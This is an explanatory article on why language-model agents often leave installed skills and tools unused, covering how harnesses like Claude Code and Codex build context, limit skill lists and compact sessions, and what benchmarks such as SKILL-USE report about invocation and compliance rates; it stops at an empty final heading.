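# Why language-model agents leave available skills and tools unused, and what competition for context has to do with it

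## What are skills and tools, and how does an agent come to use one?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can act, for instance by reading files or running commands, and then see the results. Developers commonly extend agents with tools and skills. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that fetches a weather forecast. A skill is a written procedure the agent can open when a task calls for it, such as the steps for filling in a PDF form. Adding a tool or skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. For example, an agent may do a job without opening a skill that fits it, sometimes well and sometimes badly. Developers who rely on skills therefore want to know how often this happens, and how much of it is due to all the other text the model receives at the same time.

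### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that runs the loop around the model is called a harness. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of that harness, describes the cycle. The harness assembles a text and sends it to the model, which produces either a final message to the user or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another call. One message from a user can set off hundreds of calls.

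In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's input describes a tool named "shell", which runs a command and returns the output, and lists its arguments, of which only the command is required. The model writes a call to "shell" with a command that prints the README. Codex, the harness, runs the command and appends the output to the model's input, so the model can read the file on its next pass. Because the model can't run tools itself, even a well-suited tool goes unused unless the model writes a call to it.

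### What the context holds before the user's first word

A model's context is all the text it receives on one pass. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. Anthropic says its current Claude models have a context window of one million tokens.

Much of the context is in place before the user types anything. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the text opens with a system message, the definitions of the tools and the base instructions. After these come the rules on which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, then the user's standing instructions, which Codex collects from several sources, then a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Explore the context window* has an illustrative session with these amounts:

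| What loads at the start | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting | 4,200 |
| The project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md: conventions, build commands | 1,800 |
| Notes that the agent kept from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Skill list: names and short descriptions | 450 |
| The user's own instruction file for all projects | 320 |
| Details of the computer and the current folder | 280 |
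| Names of tools from outside servers | 120 |

That makes 7,850 tokens. The request that follows, to fix a login bug, takes 45.

Measured amounts can be much higher. In *Skill Roulette*, the plan for a large experiment on whether coding agents open the skills they have, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "Reply with OK." from an empty project through four harnesses and counted the tokens in the first call. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 in all four, the median was 19,434 tokens in Claude Code, 15,556 in Codex, 7,443 in the open-source harness OpenCode and 2,300 in Pi, which is deliberately minimal. Nearly all of this is system prompt and tool definitions, which the harness sends again with every later call in the session. The choice of harness alone can change the amount of surrounding text more than eightfold before anyone installs a skill or writes an instruction file.

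### What a skill is

A skill is a folder whose central file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a description, followed by a body containing the instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the reference document for the format, limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024. The description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The document gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor example. Its better version mentions extracting text and tables, filling forms and merging files, then lists words in a user's request that indicate the skill is relevant. The body has no fixed form. The folder can also hold scripts and reference files.

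At the start of a session, the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the context. The body stays on disk until the agent opens the skill by loading the full text of SKILL.md. The agent reads any further files the body points to only when it needs them. This arrangement, called progressive disclosure, is meant to save space. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for people who build harnesses, estimates that each listed skill takes up 50 to 100 tokens and recommends keeping the body under 5,000. At those sizes, a list of twenty skills takes up 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, while their full texts could take up close to 100,000.

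By contrast, the whole text of an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md is in the context from the start, whether or not the task needs it. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic advises users to turn a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once the section has grown into a procedure. This frees space in the context, but the model then starts with only a line or two about the procedure and must decide from those whether to load the rest.

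Ordinary tools once didn't require this extra step, because the model saw their full definitions from the start, but some now do. Many tools now come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to other software. By default, Claude Code lists only the names of these tools and loads a full definition when the agent searches for it.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) made the format public on 16 October 2025, and the company released it as an open standard on 18 December. The day after that release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) listed OpenCode, Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the first adopters and noted that OpenAI was missing. A day later he added that skills had appeared in the documentation for OpenAI's Codex. By June 2026 the standard's website, Agent Skills, listed 37 products,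 including Google's Gemini CLI. GitHub (2026) had by then added a command for finding and installing skills, so a developer can write a skill once and use it in several harnesses, although the agents in those harnesses may not open it equally often.

### From a request to an opened skill

One task that Lee and colleagues wrote for their experiment shows the whole sequence. The agent works on a small JavaScript web server. To request a page, a browser sends a request line, which identifies the page, and then headers, which are lines giving further details such as the user's preferred language. This server discards everything after the request line. The task describes the fault and ends with the instruction "Make it read the headers sent with each request."

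The project contains four skills, one for this task and three for testing, quality and security work. The matching skill is named "Request header reading". Its description gives the subject ("Handles HTTP request headers"), then the operation ("Reads and stores each header sent with the request"), then when to use the skill ("Use when a server needs to access header values"). The name and description total 25 words.

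When the session starts, Claude Code looks through the project's skills folder and adds the four names and descriptions to the context, followed by the request. For its first output, the model could reasonably read the server's code, start editing, or call the harness's skill tool with the name of the header skill. If it calls the skill tool, Claude Code returns the body of SKILL.md as a message that stays in the conversation. The procedure can affect the code only from the model's next pass onward, once it is in the context. In Codex and Pi, the agent opens a skill by reading the SKILL.md file as it would any other file in the project.

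According to the Agent Skills guide, most harnesses let the model judge whether a request matches a skill's description, rather than searching for keywords. They add a short instruction beside the list of skills to load one when a task fits its description. A user can bypass the model's choice by typing the skill's name as a command.

Lee and colleagues deliberately made this case easy. The task and the skill's description share most of their important words, the instruction file is empty, and the list is short. Before the main trials begin, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 must open the matching skill in all 60 runs. If it doesn't, the researchers look for faults in the wording and revise it. They also kept the body of the skill generic because they want to measure only whether agents open it. In a working project, the body would contain what the model could not guess, such as how this server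 should store a header that arrives twice.

### Where the sequence can break

There are four points at which the header skill could fail to do its work.

1. The description does not reach the model. The harness may have left the skill out, for instance because the file lacks a description or the list has outgrown its limit.
2. The description reaches the model, but the model does not judge the skill relevant. Suppose the user had written that the site keeps forgetting which language visitors prefer. The repair may well involve headers, but the request does not mention them.
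3. The model judges the skill relevant and still does not open it. The change looks simple, the agent starts on the code, and it finishes without going back.
4. The agent opens the skill and then does not follow it.

What follows is mainly about skills that agents never open, so it focuses on the first three points. The fourth is a different problem, how well models carry out instructions they have in full, and it is covered only where it helps explain the others.

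These points can be hard to tell apart in practice. A developer can check the first by reading the text that the harness sent, and can see from the agent's tool calls whether it opened the skill. But the second and third points leave the same record, a run in which the agent never opened the skill. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know how the model interpreted the description. The model's written reasoning could help, but it is often missing. Lee and colleagues note that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models return at most a summary of their reasoning, and that Claude Code does not request one from Anthropic's models when it runs unattended.

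The result of the task is an even poorer guide to whether the agent opened the skill. A capable model can write code that reads headers without any help, so the server will work either way. Skipping the skill affects the result only when the skill contains something the model would not have done anyway. Listing a skill where the model can see it also doesn't ensure that the model will use it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after MCP, reports early experiments in which models often ignored available skills and went straight to the tools, and sometimes failed before they found the skill.

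### Three measures

Researchers use several measures of how often agents open skills, and these are not interchangeable. The invocation rate is the share of runs in which the agent opens the relevant skill. Skill recall is the share of a task's relevant skills that the agent opens. The zero-load rate is the share of runs in which the agent opens no skills.

Suppose a user asks for the header change and for tests of it, so that two of the listed skills are relevant, and an agent does the job ten times from the same starting point:

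| Runs | Header skill | Testing skill | Unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | opened | opened | not opened |
| 3 | opened | not opened | not opened |
| 1 | not opened | not opened | opened |
| 2 | not opened | not opened | not opened |

The agent opened the header skill in 7 of the 10 runs, an invocation rate of 70%, and the testing skill in 4, a rate of 40%. Each run had two relevant skills, so the agent had 20 chances to open one and took 11, for a skill recall of 55%. The zero-load rate is 20%. The run in which the agent opened only an unrelated skill counts as a miss for the invocation rates and recall but does not raise the zero-load rate, so that rate can be low even when the agent chooses poorly.

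Lee and colleagues count a skill as opened when a tool call returns at least part of its SKILL.md to the agent or to a helper agent it started. A call that ends in an error does not count, and opening the same skill twice counts once.

A rate of opening skills that seems acceptable for one skill can be too low for a job that needs several. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a job needs four skills and the agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four in about 13% of runs. At 0.9 each, the figure is only about 66%. The calculation assumes that the four decisions are independent and that the agent never goes back for a skill it missed.

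## How often do agents leave a relevant skill unopened?

How often agents leave a relevant skill unopened depends on the model, the harness and the work. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, tested eight models on tasks that each had a matching skill. In Claude Code, the best model left the skill unopened in about 3% of runs and the worst in about 68%. In tests by Vercel, a web-hosting company, agents left a skill unopened in 56% of cases.

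### How SKILL-USE scores an agent

Han and colleagues selected 79 skills in nine fields, including databases, security and document processing, from 105,586 GitHub skills and candidates from two earlier benchmarks. They kept a skill only if it asked for something a strong model would not do unprompted and if doing it left evidence they could check. For instance, a strong model may well know to limit how often clients can call a web service, but it would not guess the threshold a particular skill sets, or that the limit applies per user rather than per network address. An agent that skips one of these skills therefore misses instructions it would probably not have followed by chance.

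The researchers wrote 177 tasks for the 79 skills, using real files in an isolated environment. The requests read like those of an ordinary user and do not reveal the procedure. The agent at first sees only the skill's name, description and file path, as in an ordinary session.

Each run gets three scores. Trigger is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 if it does not, so the average Trigger over many runs is the invocation rate. Compliance is the share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carries out, with some steps weighted more heavily than others. Boundary is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respects. Han and colleagues combine the three as follows:

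Skill-Use score = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

Suppose an agent opens the skill, carries out 60% of the steps by weight and breaks none of the prohibitions. Its score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.72. An agent that did the same work without opening the skill would score 0. Finishing the user's task does not affect the score.

A program determines Trigger from the record of the run. Programs also check what they can of Compliance and Boundary, but a language model, GPT-5.4, judges the rest, so those two scores are less certain.

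### Rates by model and harness

The table gives the average Trigger for each model in two harnesses and the average Compliance in the runs where the agent opened the skill.

| Model | Trigger, Claude Code | Trigger, Codex | Compliance after opening, Claude Code | Compliance after opening, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.625 | 0.490 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.966 | 0.836 | 0.606 | 0.626 |
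| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.940 | 0.881 | 0.638 | 0.626 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.592 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.590 | 0.304 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.337 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.324 | 0.650 | 0.588 | 0.571 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.324 | 0.706 | 0.638 | 0.599 |

In Claude Code, four of the eight models opened the skill in at least 83% of runs, and the other four did so in fewer than half. The strongest models nearly always opened a single skill that matched the task well, but they were also the most likely to open skills on tasks that did not need them.

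The harness makes a large difference to how often agents open the skill. Averaged over the eight models, agents left it unopened in 36% of runs in Claude Code and 21% in Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 each opened it at least twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.7 opened it less often in Codex (83.6%) than in Claude Code (96.6%). The experiment does not identify the cause, because the two harnesses differ in their system prompts, their tools and how an agent opens a skill.

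Some of the difference between models could also come from the software that connects them to a harness. Han and colleagues left out Google's Gemini models because the relay software altered the skill tool's fields, and the models could not call it. If nobody had noticed, the models would have appeared never to open skills.

The paper gives two Skill-Use scores for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, 0.267 and 0.202. Only the lower one fits the table, because GLM-5.1 opened the skill in 32.4% of runs and averaged 0.636 in those, which gives 0.206 overall. The lower of the two scores also fits better for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Max, so the low Trigger rates for these models look sound.

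*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, shows an even wider gap between the two harnesses. It tested nine models on 154 biomedical tasks, each with a matching skill. When agents decided for themselves whether to open the skill, they did so in 12% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, although Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 Code had similar rates in both. When the request included an instruction to read the skill, agents did so in at least 97% of runs in either harness.

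The low rates in this benchmark partly reflect how Hua and colleagues chose the tasks. They took 113 of the 154 from earlier benchmarks, keeping only those that an agent failed when left to decide whether to use the skill and completed when told to use it. This favours tasks on which agents tend to skip the skill. In a separate experiment with 87 tasks that they wrote themselves and did not screen this way, the agent opened the skill in 54 (62%). The rate varied widely between skills. The agent opened a skill for screening the abstracts of medical papers in 4 of 20 tasks, and one for judging evidence about genetic variants in 24 of 27.

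### The same model on different work

A model that nearly always opens skills in one test may never open them in another. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) installed 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). They had seven combinations of model and harness carry out 40 audits each, without telling the agents to use the skills.

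| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent opened any skill |
|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 |
| Antigravity (Google's harness), Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 |

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code opened the skill in 94% of runs in SKILL-USE, but it opened none of the 83 skills in the study by Gao and colleagues. Choosing the wrong skill can't explain this, because they counted an audit if the agent opened any of the 83.

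The two tests differ in ways that could matter. The smart-contract agents had a long list of skills for much the same job, and Han and colleagues also saw rates fall when they listed ten skills instead of one. The list of 83 may not have fit in the space the harness allows. The model could also attempt the work without skills. Opus 4.8 found 62 of the 120 known flaws with no skills installed and 64 with the 83 skills installed but unopened. GPT-5.5 in Codex, the only combination that opened skills in every audit, found 79 flaws without skills and 97 with them.

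GPT-5.5 seems to vary just as much. In Claude Code, it opened the skill in 97% of SKILL-USE runs. On the medical tasks in the same harness, it answered 18% correctly with the skill available and 20% without it. Hua and colleagues give opening rates only as averages over the nine models, but the similar scores suggest that GPT-5.5 rarely opened the skill.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model largely determines whether an agent opens skills and that the harness matters little. Their evidence for the model's effect is good, since GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits in Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none in the same harness. Their evidence about the harness is much weaker because it rests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which opened a skill in only 1 of 120 audits across three harnesses. With rates so close to zero, a difference between harnesses would be hard to detect. In SKILL-USE, however,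 DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the skill twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code.

### Opening a skill without following it

Even after opening the skill, no model in SKILL-USE averaged more than 0.638 on Compliance, so agents missed over a third of the prescribed steps by weight. Models that open skills readily do not necessarily follow them well. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened the skill in nearly every run but scored 0.490, while GLM-5.1 in Claude Code opened it in a third of runs and scored 0.638, the same as Claude Opus 4.8.

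That comparison may make GLM-5.1 look better than it is, because its score covers only the tasks on which it opened the skill, and those could be the easier ones. *Skill Following* (2026), a study of skills for programming problems, warns of the same selection bias and instead compares results with and without skills on the same tasks.

Following only part of a skill can be worse than having no skill at all. Han and colleagues compared each of 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with a run of the same model on the same task with no skills available. Agents with a Skill-Use score below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without skills, and agents with higher scores completed more. The researchers' explanation is that an agent may commit to the tools or format a skill prescribes and then fail to finish the procedure.

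In one of the medical runs, an agent read a skill's rule but did not apply it. The agent, which ran a model called Atria in Codex, had to calculate a patient's "delta gap" from the levels of sodium, chloride and bicarbonate in the blood. The skill defined this as the anion gap (sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate) minus 12. For this patient, the anion gap was 130 − (96 + 12) = 22, so the delta gap was 22 − 12 = 10. The agent opened the skill and described the rule as "unambiguous", but then used a different definition it had learned in training and answered −2. When the request included an instruction to read the skill and apply its steps, the same model answered 10.

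This failure occurred in other runs too. Hua and colleagues looked at tasks on which agents opened the skill both when left to decide and when told to use it. Agents got 69% of these tasks right in Claude Code and 64% in Codex when they decided for themselves, but about 85% in both when told to use the skill. An invocation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often agents benefit from a skill, and the true figure can be much lower.

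### Jobs that need several skills

Misses add up quickly when a job needs more than one skill, as in Lee and colleagues' example, where a rate of 0.6 for each of four skills came to 13% for all four. The same calculation with rates from SKILL-USE gives the following:

| Model and harness | Rate for one skill | Chance of opening all four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0.966 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Codex | 0.836 | 49% |
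| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 0.650 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 0.324 | 1% |

Even the best of these agents would miss at least one skill in about one job in eight. The figures again assume that decisions are independent, and they also assume that an average over many tasks applies to every skill.

An average invocation rate doesn't show whether an agent skips the same skills each time it repeats a job. Suppose two agents each have a rate of 50%. One opens each skill half the time, roughly at random, so on any job that needs four skills it has about a 6% chance of opening all of them. The other always opens the same half of the skills and never opens the rest, so it succeeds every time on some jobs and fails every time on others. The first agent's failures can't be traced to particular skills, but a developer could fix the second agent's by finding the skills it never opens and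 rewriting their descriptions or naming them in the request.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run the same task repeatedly with nothing changed. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale for *One Skill Too Many*, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. They repeated 512 combinations of model, task and installed skills two or three times. In any two runs of the same combination, the agent made the same choice about whether to use a given skill 89% of the time. That suggests the second imaginary agent is closer to the truth, although chance still plays a part. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the sample appears to include combinations in which the skill was not installed, so the agent could not have used it in any run.

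### The plan for 20,400 trials

Lee and colleagues intend to measure this on a far larger scale in *Skill Roulette*, a registered report. They published the questions, methods and statistical tests before collecting the data. They plan 20,400 trials with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the web server in the header example, and the tasks cover writing code, testing, quality and security.

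Apart from the baseline, each row of the table corresponds to one of nine hypotheses.

| What the researchers change | Example | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | One matching skill and three others | 2,160 |
| Detail in the name and description | A meaningless name with a full description | 5,120 |
| Competing skills | Four near-duplicates of the same skill | 960 |
| Agreement between name and description | A name about testing, a description about security | 960 |
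| Number of listed skills | 1, 6, 14 or 140 | 1,280 |
| Instructions that discourage skills or contradict the task | A warning in a code comment or the system prompt | 4,800 |
| Instructions to use skills | "Use skills where relevant." | 2,560 |
| Wording of the request | A description of the fault with no instruction to fix it | 1,920 |
| Number of tasks in one request | All four tasks together | 320 |
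| Presence of a skill for something the user did not ask for | Whether the agent then runs the tests anyway | 320 |

The last hypothesis concerns side effects. The other eight are about whether agents open skills.

A single trial shows only whether the agent opened the skill that time, and an agent that opens it 60% of the time will often produce the same result as one that opens it 95% of the time. The baseline therefore has 60 identical trials for each kind of work in each combination of model and harness. Sonnet 5.5 must first open the skill in all 60 runs in Claude Code. An agent with a true rate of 95% would do that less than 5% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is above 95%.

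Most of the other conditions have only ten trials for each kind of work, model and harness, which keeps the estimated cost of the whole study under $2,000. With so few trials, the study will often miss small effects. A single comparison would detect a drop in the invocation rate from 95% to 70% only about half the time, and a similar difference from a starting rate of 50% only 18% of the time. A result that is not statistically significant will therefore be weak evidence that a change makes no difference.

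The November 2026 version of the study contains the plan and no results. The study should be a more reliable guide to what changes the rate, and to how consistent agents are, than to how often developers will run into the problem. Because Sonnet 5.5 must pass the 60-run test in Claude Code, the baseline there will be high by design. Lee and colleagues also say their rates will not carry over to established projects, which have longer histories and more complicated code.

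### Newer models

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have had successors since these measurements, but results for newer models are scarce. The most encouraging come from *Learning by Doing* (2026), in which three smaller, cheaper models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) read a skill in about 93 to 100% of runs. They had to choose from lists of dozens of skills, including a list of 31 in a test of customer support for a bank.

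However, the conditions were unusually favourable. A stronger model first worked through the tasks, and a product from the company Zep turned its successful runs into skills. The cheaper models then did the same tasks with those skills available, so the skill descriptions closely matched the work. The people who ran the study also build the product. The figure also counts every run in which the agent read any skill, even if it was the wrong one. It shows that newer models can open skills very consistently, but not whether they would do so with skills that strangers wrote for other projects.

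*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is testing eleven models in four harnesses, but its November 2026 version has no results yet. The models include some of the strongest current ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In one condition a person selects the relevant skills for the agent, and in another the agent has to choose from an installed library. The researchers will record which skills each agent had available and which it opened. So far there are only four tasks, all from materials science and biology, with three runs of each. With memory of earlier runs switched off, each model therefore has only twelve runs per harness for measuring how often it opens a skill from the library.

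## Does the skill's description reach the model and stay there?

An agent can decide to open a skill only if the skill's name, and preferably its description, is in the context. Harnesses limit the space for the list of skills and shorten or remove descriptions when the list exceeds that limit. The list may also disappear in a long session, when the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Some of the misses that benchmarks record could therefore start with a missing or shortened entry in the list, before the model makes any choice.

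### How harnesses limit the list

Claude Code limits its list of skill names and descriptions to 1% of the model's context window. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the list always includes every skill's name. If the full list is too long, Claude Code removes descriptions until it fits, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. It also cuts any single description at 1,536 characters, even when there is room for more.

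This order protects the skills people use most, but a skill that agents rarely open is among the first to lose its description. The model then sees only the name, so agents will probably open the skill even less often. A newly installed skill may have the same problem because nobody has used it yet. How much this matters depends on how well the name describes the skill. "Request header reading" gives a rough idea of the skill's purpose, but a name like "legacy-context" gives very little.

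Codex has a different rule, described in Vaughan's *The 2% Ceiling* (2026). It lists each skill's name, description and file path, and limits the list to 2% of the context window. If the list exceeds that limit, Codex shortens the descriptions to fit and warns the user. A shortened description may keep its subject but lose the explanation of when to use the skill, which usually comes last. Putting the main use first therefore helps in both harnesses.

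Claude Code used to omit skills entirely when the list was too long. In December 2025, according to the blog post *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), the default limit was 15,000 characters, and Claude Code gave no warning when it left skills out. The system prompt also told the model never to use a skill that was not listed, so an agent that ignored an omitted skill was following its instructions.

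### How many descriptions fit

In November, *Cutting 160 Claude Code skill descriptions to 130 characters* (rulestack, 2026) tested the limit on the skill list's length with Opus 5.5, which has a million-token context window. The list stopped at 30,000 characters. With every description cut to 130 characters, all 160 skills fit in Claude Code 2.1.319, but one no longer fit in 2.1.322.

The 30,000-character limit is lower than the 1% rule would give. One per cent of a million tokens is 10,000 tokens, or nearly 40,000 characters of ordinary English. Claude Code may count three characters per token, which would give exactly 30,000, or it may have a separate maximum.

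The test also shows roughly how much space the names and formatting need. The 160 descriptions took up 160 × 130 = 20,800 characters, which left 9,200 for everything else, or about 57 per skill. If every skill needs those 57 characters, the number of skills that fit with full descriptions is the limit divided by the sum of the description length and 57. The last column of the table assumes that the limit shrinks in proportion to the window.

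| Length of each description | Skills that fit, 1,000,000-token window (30,000 characters) | Skills that fit, 200,000-token window (6,000 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 characters | 160 | 32 |
| 300 characters | 84 | 16 |
| 500 characters | 53 | 10 |
| 1,024 characters (the most the open format allows) | 27 | 5 |

The header skill in the earlier example has a description of about 130 characters, so the larger window has room for about 160 skills like it.

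Skills beyond these numbers are listed by name only. Suppose a user installs 160 skills with descriptions of 300 characters each. The names and formatting take up 160 × 57 = 9,120 characters, which leaves 20,880 for descriptions. That is enough for 69 skills, so the other 91 appear without descriptions.

A project's own skills also share space with skills from elsewhere. In October, rulestack (2026) started Claude Code in an empty folder and found a skill list of 18,962 characters, all from outside the project (*What fills Claude Code's first request*). If the limit is 30,000 characters, about 59 more skills with 130-character descriptions would fit. Switching off the skill tool removed the list but saved only 913 tokens, because another tool's description grew from 3,480 to 20,256 characters to include material it normally loads from a skill.

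The limit has probably changed between versions, so calculations like these are not reliable on their own. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, Crosley describes having 84 skills in Claude Code. Five lost their descriptions when the descriptions totalled 21,848 characters, and none did when they totalled 9,885. Crosley first calculated that the list was 119% over its limit, but withdrew the figure because it relied on a guess about the window size. Crosley also cites reports that Claude Code bases the limit on a 200,000-token window even when the model has a larger one. Those reports do not seem to hold for the November versions, because the 30,000 characters that rulestack measured are far more than 1% of a 200,000-token window.

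These numbers may help explain why Claude Opus 4.8 opened none of the 83 skills installed in Claude Code in the smart-contract study by Gao and colleagues. A list of 83 skills fits into 30,000 characters only if the descriptions average about 300 characters or less. If the same limit applied to the version used in the study, some descriptions may have been missing. But under the current rules the model would still have seen all 83 names, so a lack of space is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

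### Tools the model has to search for

Claude Code also saves space by waiting to load the definitions of tools from MCP servers until the agent searches for them. Users can instead have all definitions loaded at the start, either always or only if they fit within 10% of the context window.

If a weather forecast tool's definition is in the context, the model can read that the tool predicts rain and call it when a user asks whether to move a picnic. If the definition is deferred, the model must first guess from the tool's name that a search is worthwhile, the search must return the right tool, and the model must then decide to call it. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, a figure invented for this example, the agent would call the tool in only 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Every added step that can fail lowers the rate. But deferring definitions also leaves less text to compete with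 the ones the agent does load, so the overall effect could go either way.

Sometimes even the tools' names are missing from the model's context. In rulestack's tests, two runs of the same configuration started with 23,624 and 24,410 tokens. The 786-token difference came from one remote service, whose tool names were listed only in the second run. In the first, the agent had no sign that those tools existed. A developer who looked only at the configuration would have concluded that the agent ignored them.

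### What survives when a session is summarised

When the context fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Users can also start this process, called compaction, with /compact. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, reports that on 5 December Claude Code offered to set automatic compaction at 400,000 tokens, even though some models have a window of a million tokens. Spletzer prefers to stay under 200,000 and avoid compaction altogether.

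The table shows what an earlier version of Anthropic's guide to the context window lists as surviving.

| Content | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Loaded again from disk |
| CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | Missing until the agent reads a file in that subfolder |
| Text of skills the agent has opened | First 5,000 tokens of each, up to 25,000 in total |
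| List of available skills | Not restored |

The last row matters most for skills the agent has not opened yet. Suppose a user spends hours on the web server's tests, Claude Code compacts the session, and the user then asks for the header change. The testing skill is still in context because the agent opened it earlier, but the header skill's description is gone, so the model may have no reason to look for that skill. Anthropic revises Claude Code often and may have changed this since. Developers can check by asking the agent right after compaction which skills are available.

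Opened skills can disappear too. Claude Code restores the most recently invoked ones first, so an agent that has opened six skills of 5,000 tokens each loses the one it invoked least recently. It also cuts off the end of any skill longer than 5,000 tokens, so Anthropic advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top.

In practice, restoring an opened skill has not always worked. *What survives /compact in Claude Code* (rulestack, 2026) reports eight compactions run in October. The main CLAUDE.md came back every time, but the text of an opened skill was missing twice. Both failures occurred in sessions that rulestack had resumed through Claude Code's non-interactive mode. Eight trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can stop following a skill because the text is gone.

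### Whether subagents receive the list

An agent can hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. In the example session in Anthropic's guide, the subagent has access to the same skills and MCP servers as the main agent, but it receives a short task description from the main agent instead of the conversation.

A subagent can have the right skill in its list but not receive the words in the user's request that would have pointed to it. If a user mentions request headers and the main agent passes on only "find out why the language setting is lost", the task matches a skill about headers much less closely. An instruction to use skills can get lost too. Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without CLAUDE.md, so a rule in that file does not reach them.

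Developers can avoid the problem for subagents they define themselves by naming a skill in the subagent's settings. Claude Code then loads the skill's full text at the start, so the subagent does not have to choose it.

Subagent descriptions also compete for space in the main context, because the main agent needs them to decide when to use each subagent. Claude Code warns the user when these descriptions exceed 15,000 tokens in total. That threshold is higher than the limit on the skill list, even in a million-token context window.

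### Does an instruction fade while it is still there?

Text that stays in the context may still lose its effect as the conversation grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises two benchmarks that have tested this with instructions that apply to a whole conversation.

SEQUOR (2026) tests whether models keep following constraints on style, language, format and length, drawn from real conversations, over 50 turns. With a single constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% when several constraints were given at the start, and by more than 40% when they were added one at a time. Replacing a constraint midway brought accuracy back to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

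Models thus follow a single instruction almost as well after 50 turns, and most of the decline appears when they have to follow several at once. An agent's instruction to check its skills is usually one of many in the system prompt, so the larger figures may be more relevant.

The older benchmark, MMMT-IF (2024), helps explain the decline. Models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns. Between questions they received up to six requirements for the form of their answers, such as a limit on sentence length or a word they had to include. Averaged over three models, the share of requirements they met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Later turns had both more requirements and more text, so either could have caused this drop. But repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 percentage points on average. The number of requirements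 was the same, so much of the difficulty lay in finding them across the conversation.

MMMT-IF tested models that are now old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the size of the effect may well be different today. Repetition still helped in a 2026 study by Mittal, which Kutomanov also describes. As requirements accumulated, models met all of them together much less often, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought the rate back to 90 to 100%.

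None of these studies involved skills. Their instructions applied to every answer, whereas an agent may need a given skill only once, at an unpredictable point. If the effect carries over to skills, agents should miss more of them late in a session than early on, and a reminder next to the latest request should help. Decline within a single coding session is a separate matter, discussed later with long instruction files.

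When a model stops following a skill, it can look as if the skill's text has left the context. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic advised that when an opened skill seems to stop working after the first response, its text is usually still in the context and the model is choosing another approach. Anthropic now advises putting any rule that must hold every time into a hook, which is a command attached to a set point, such as before each file edit. Claude Code runs the hook automatically at that point, whether or not the rule is still in the context or the model would have followed it.

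### How to tell a missing skill from an ignored one

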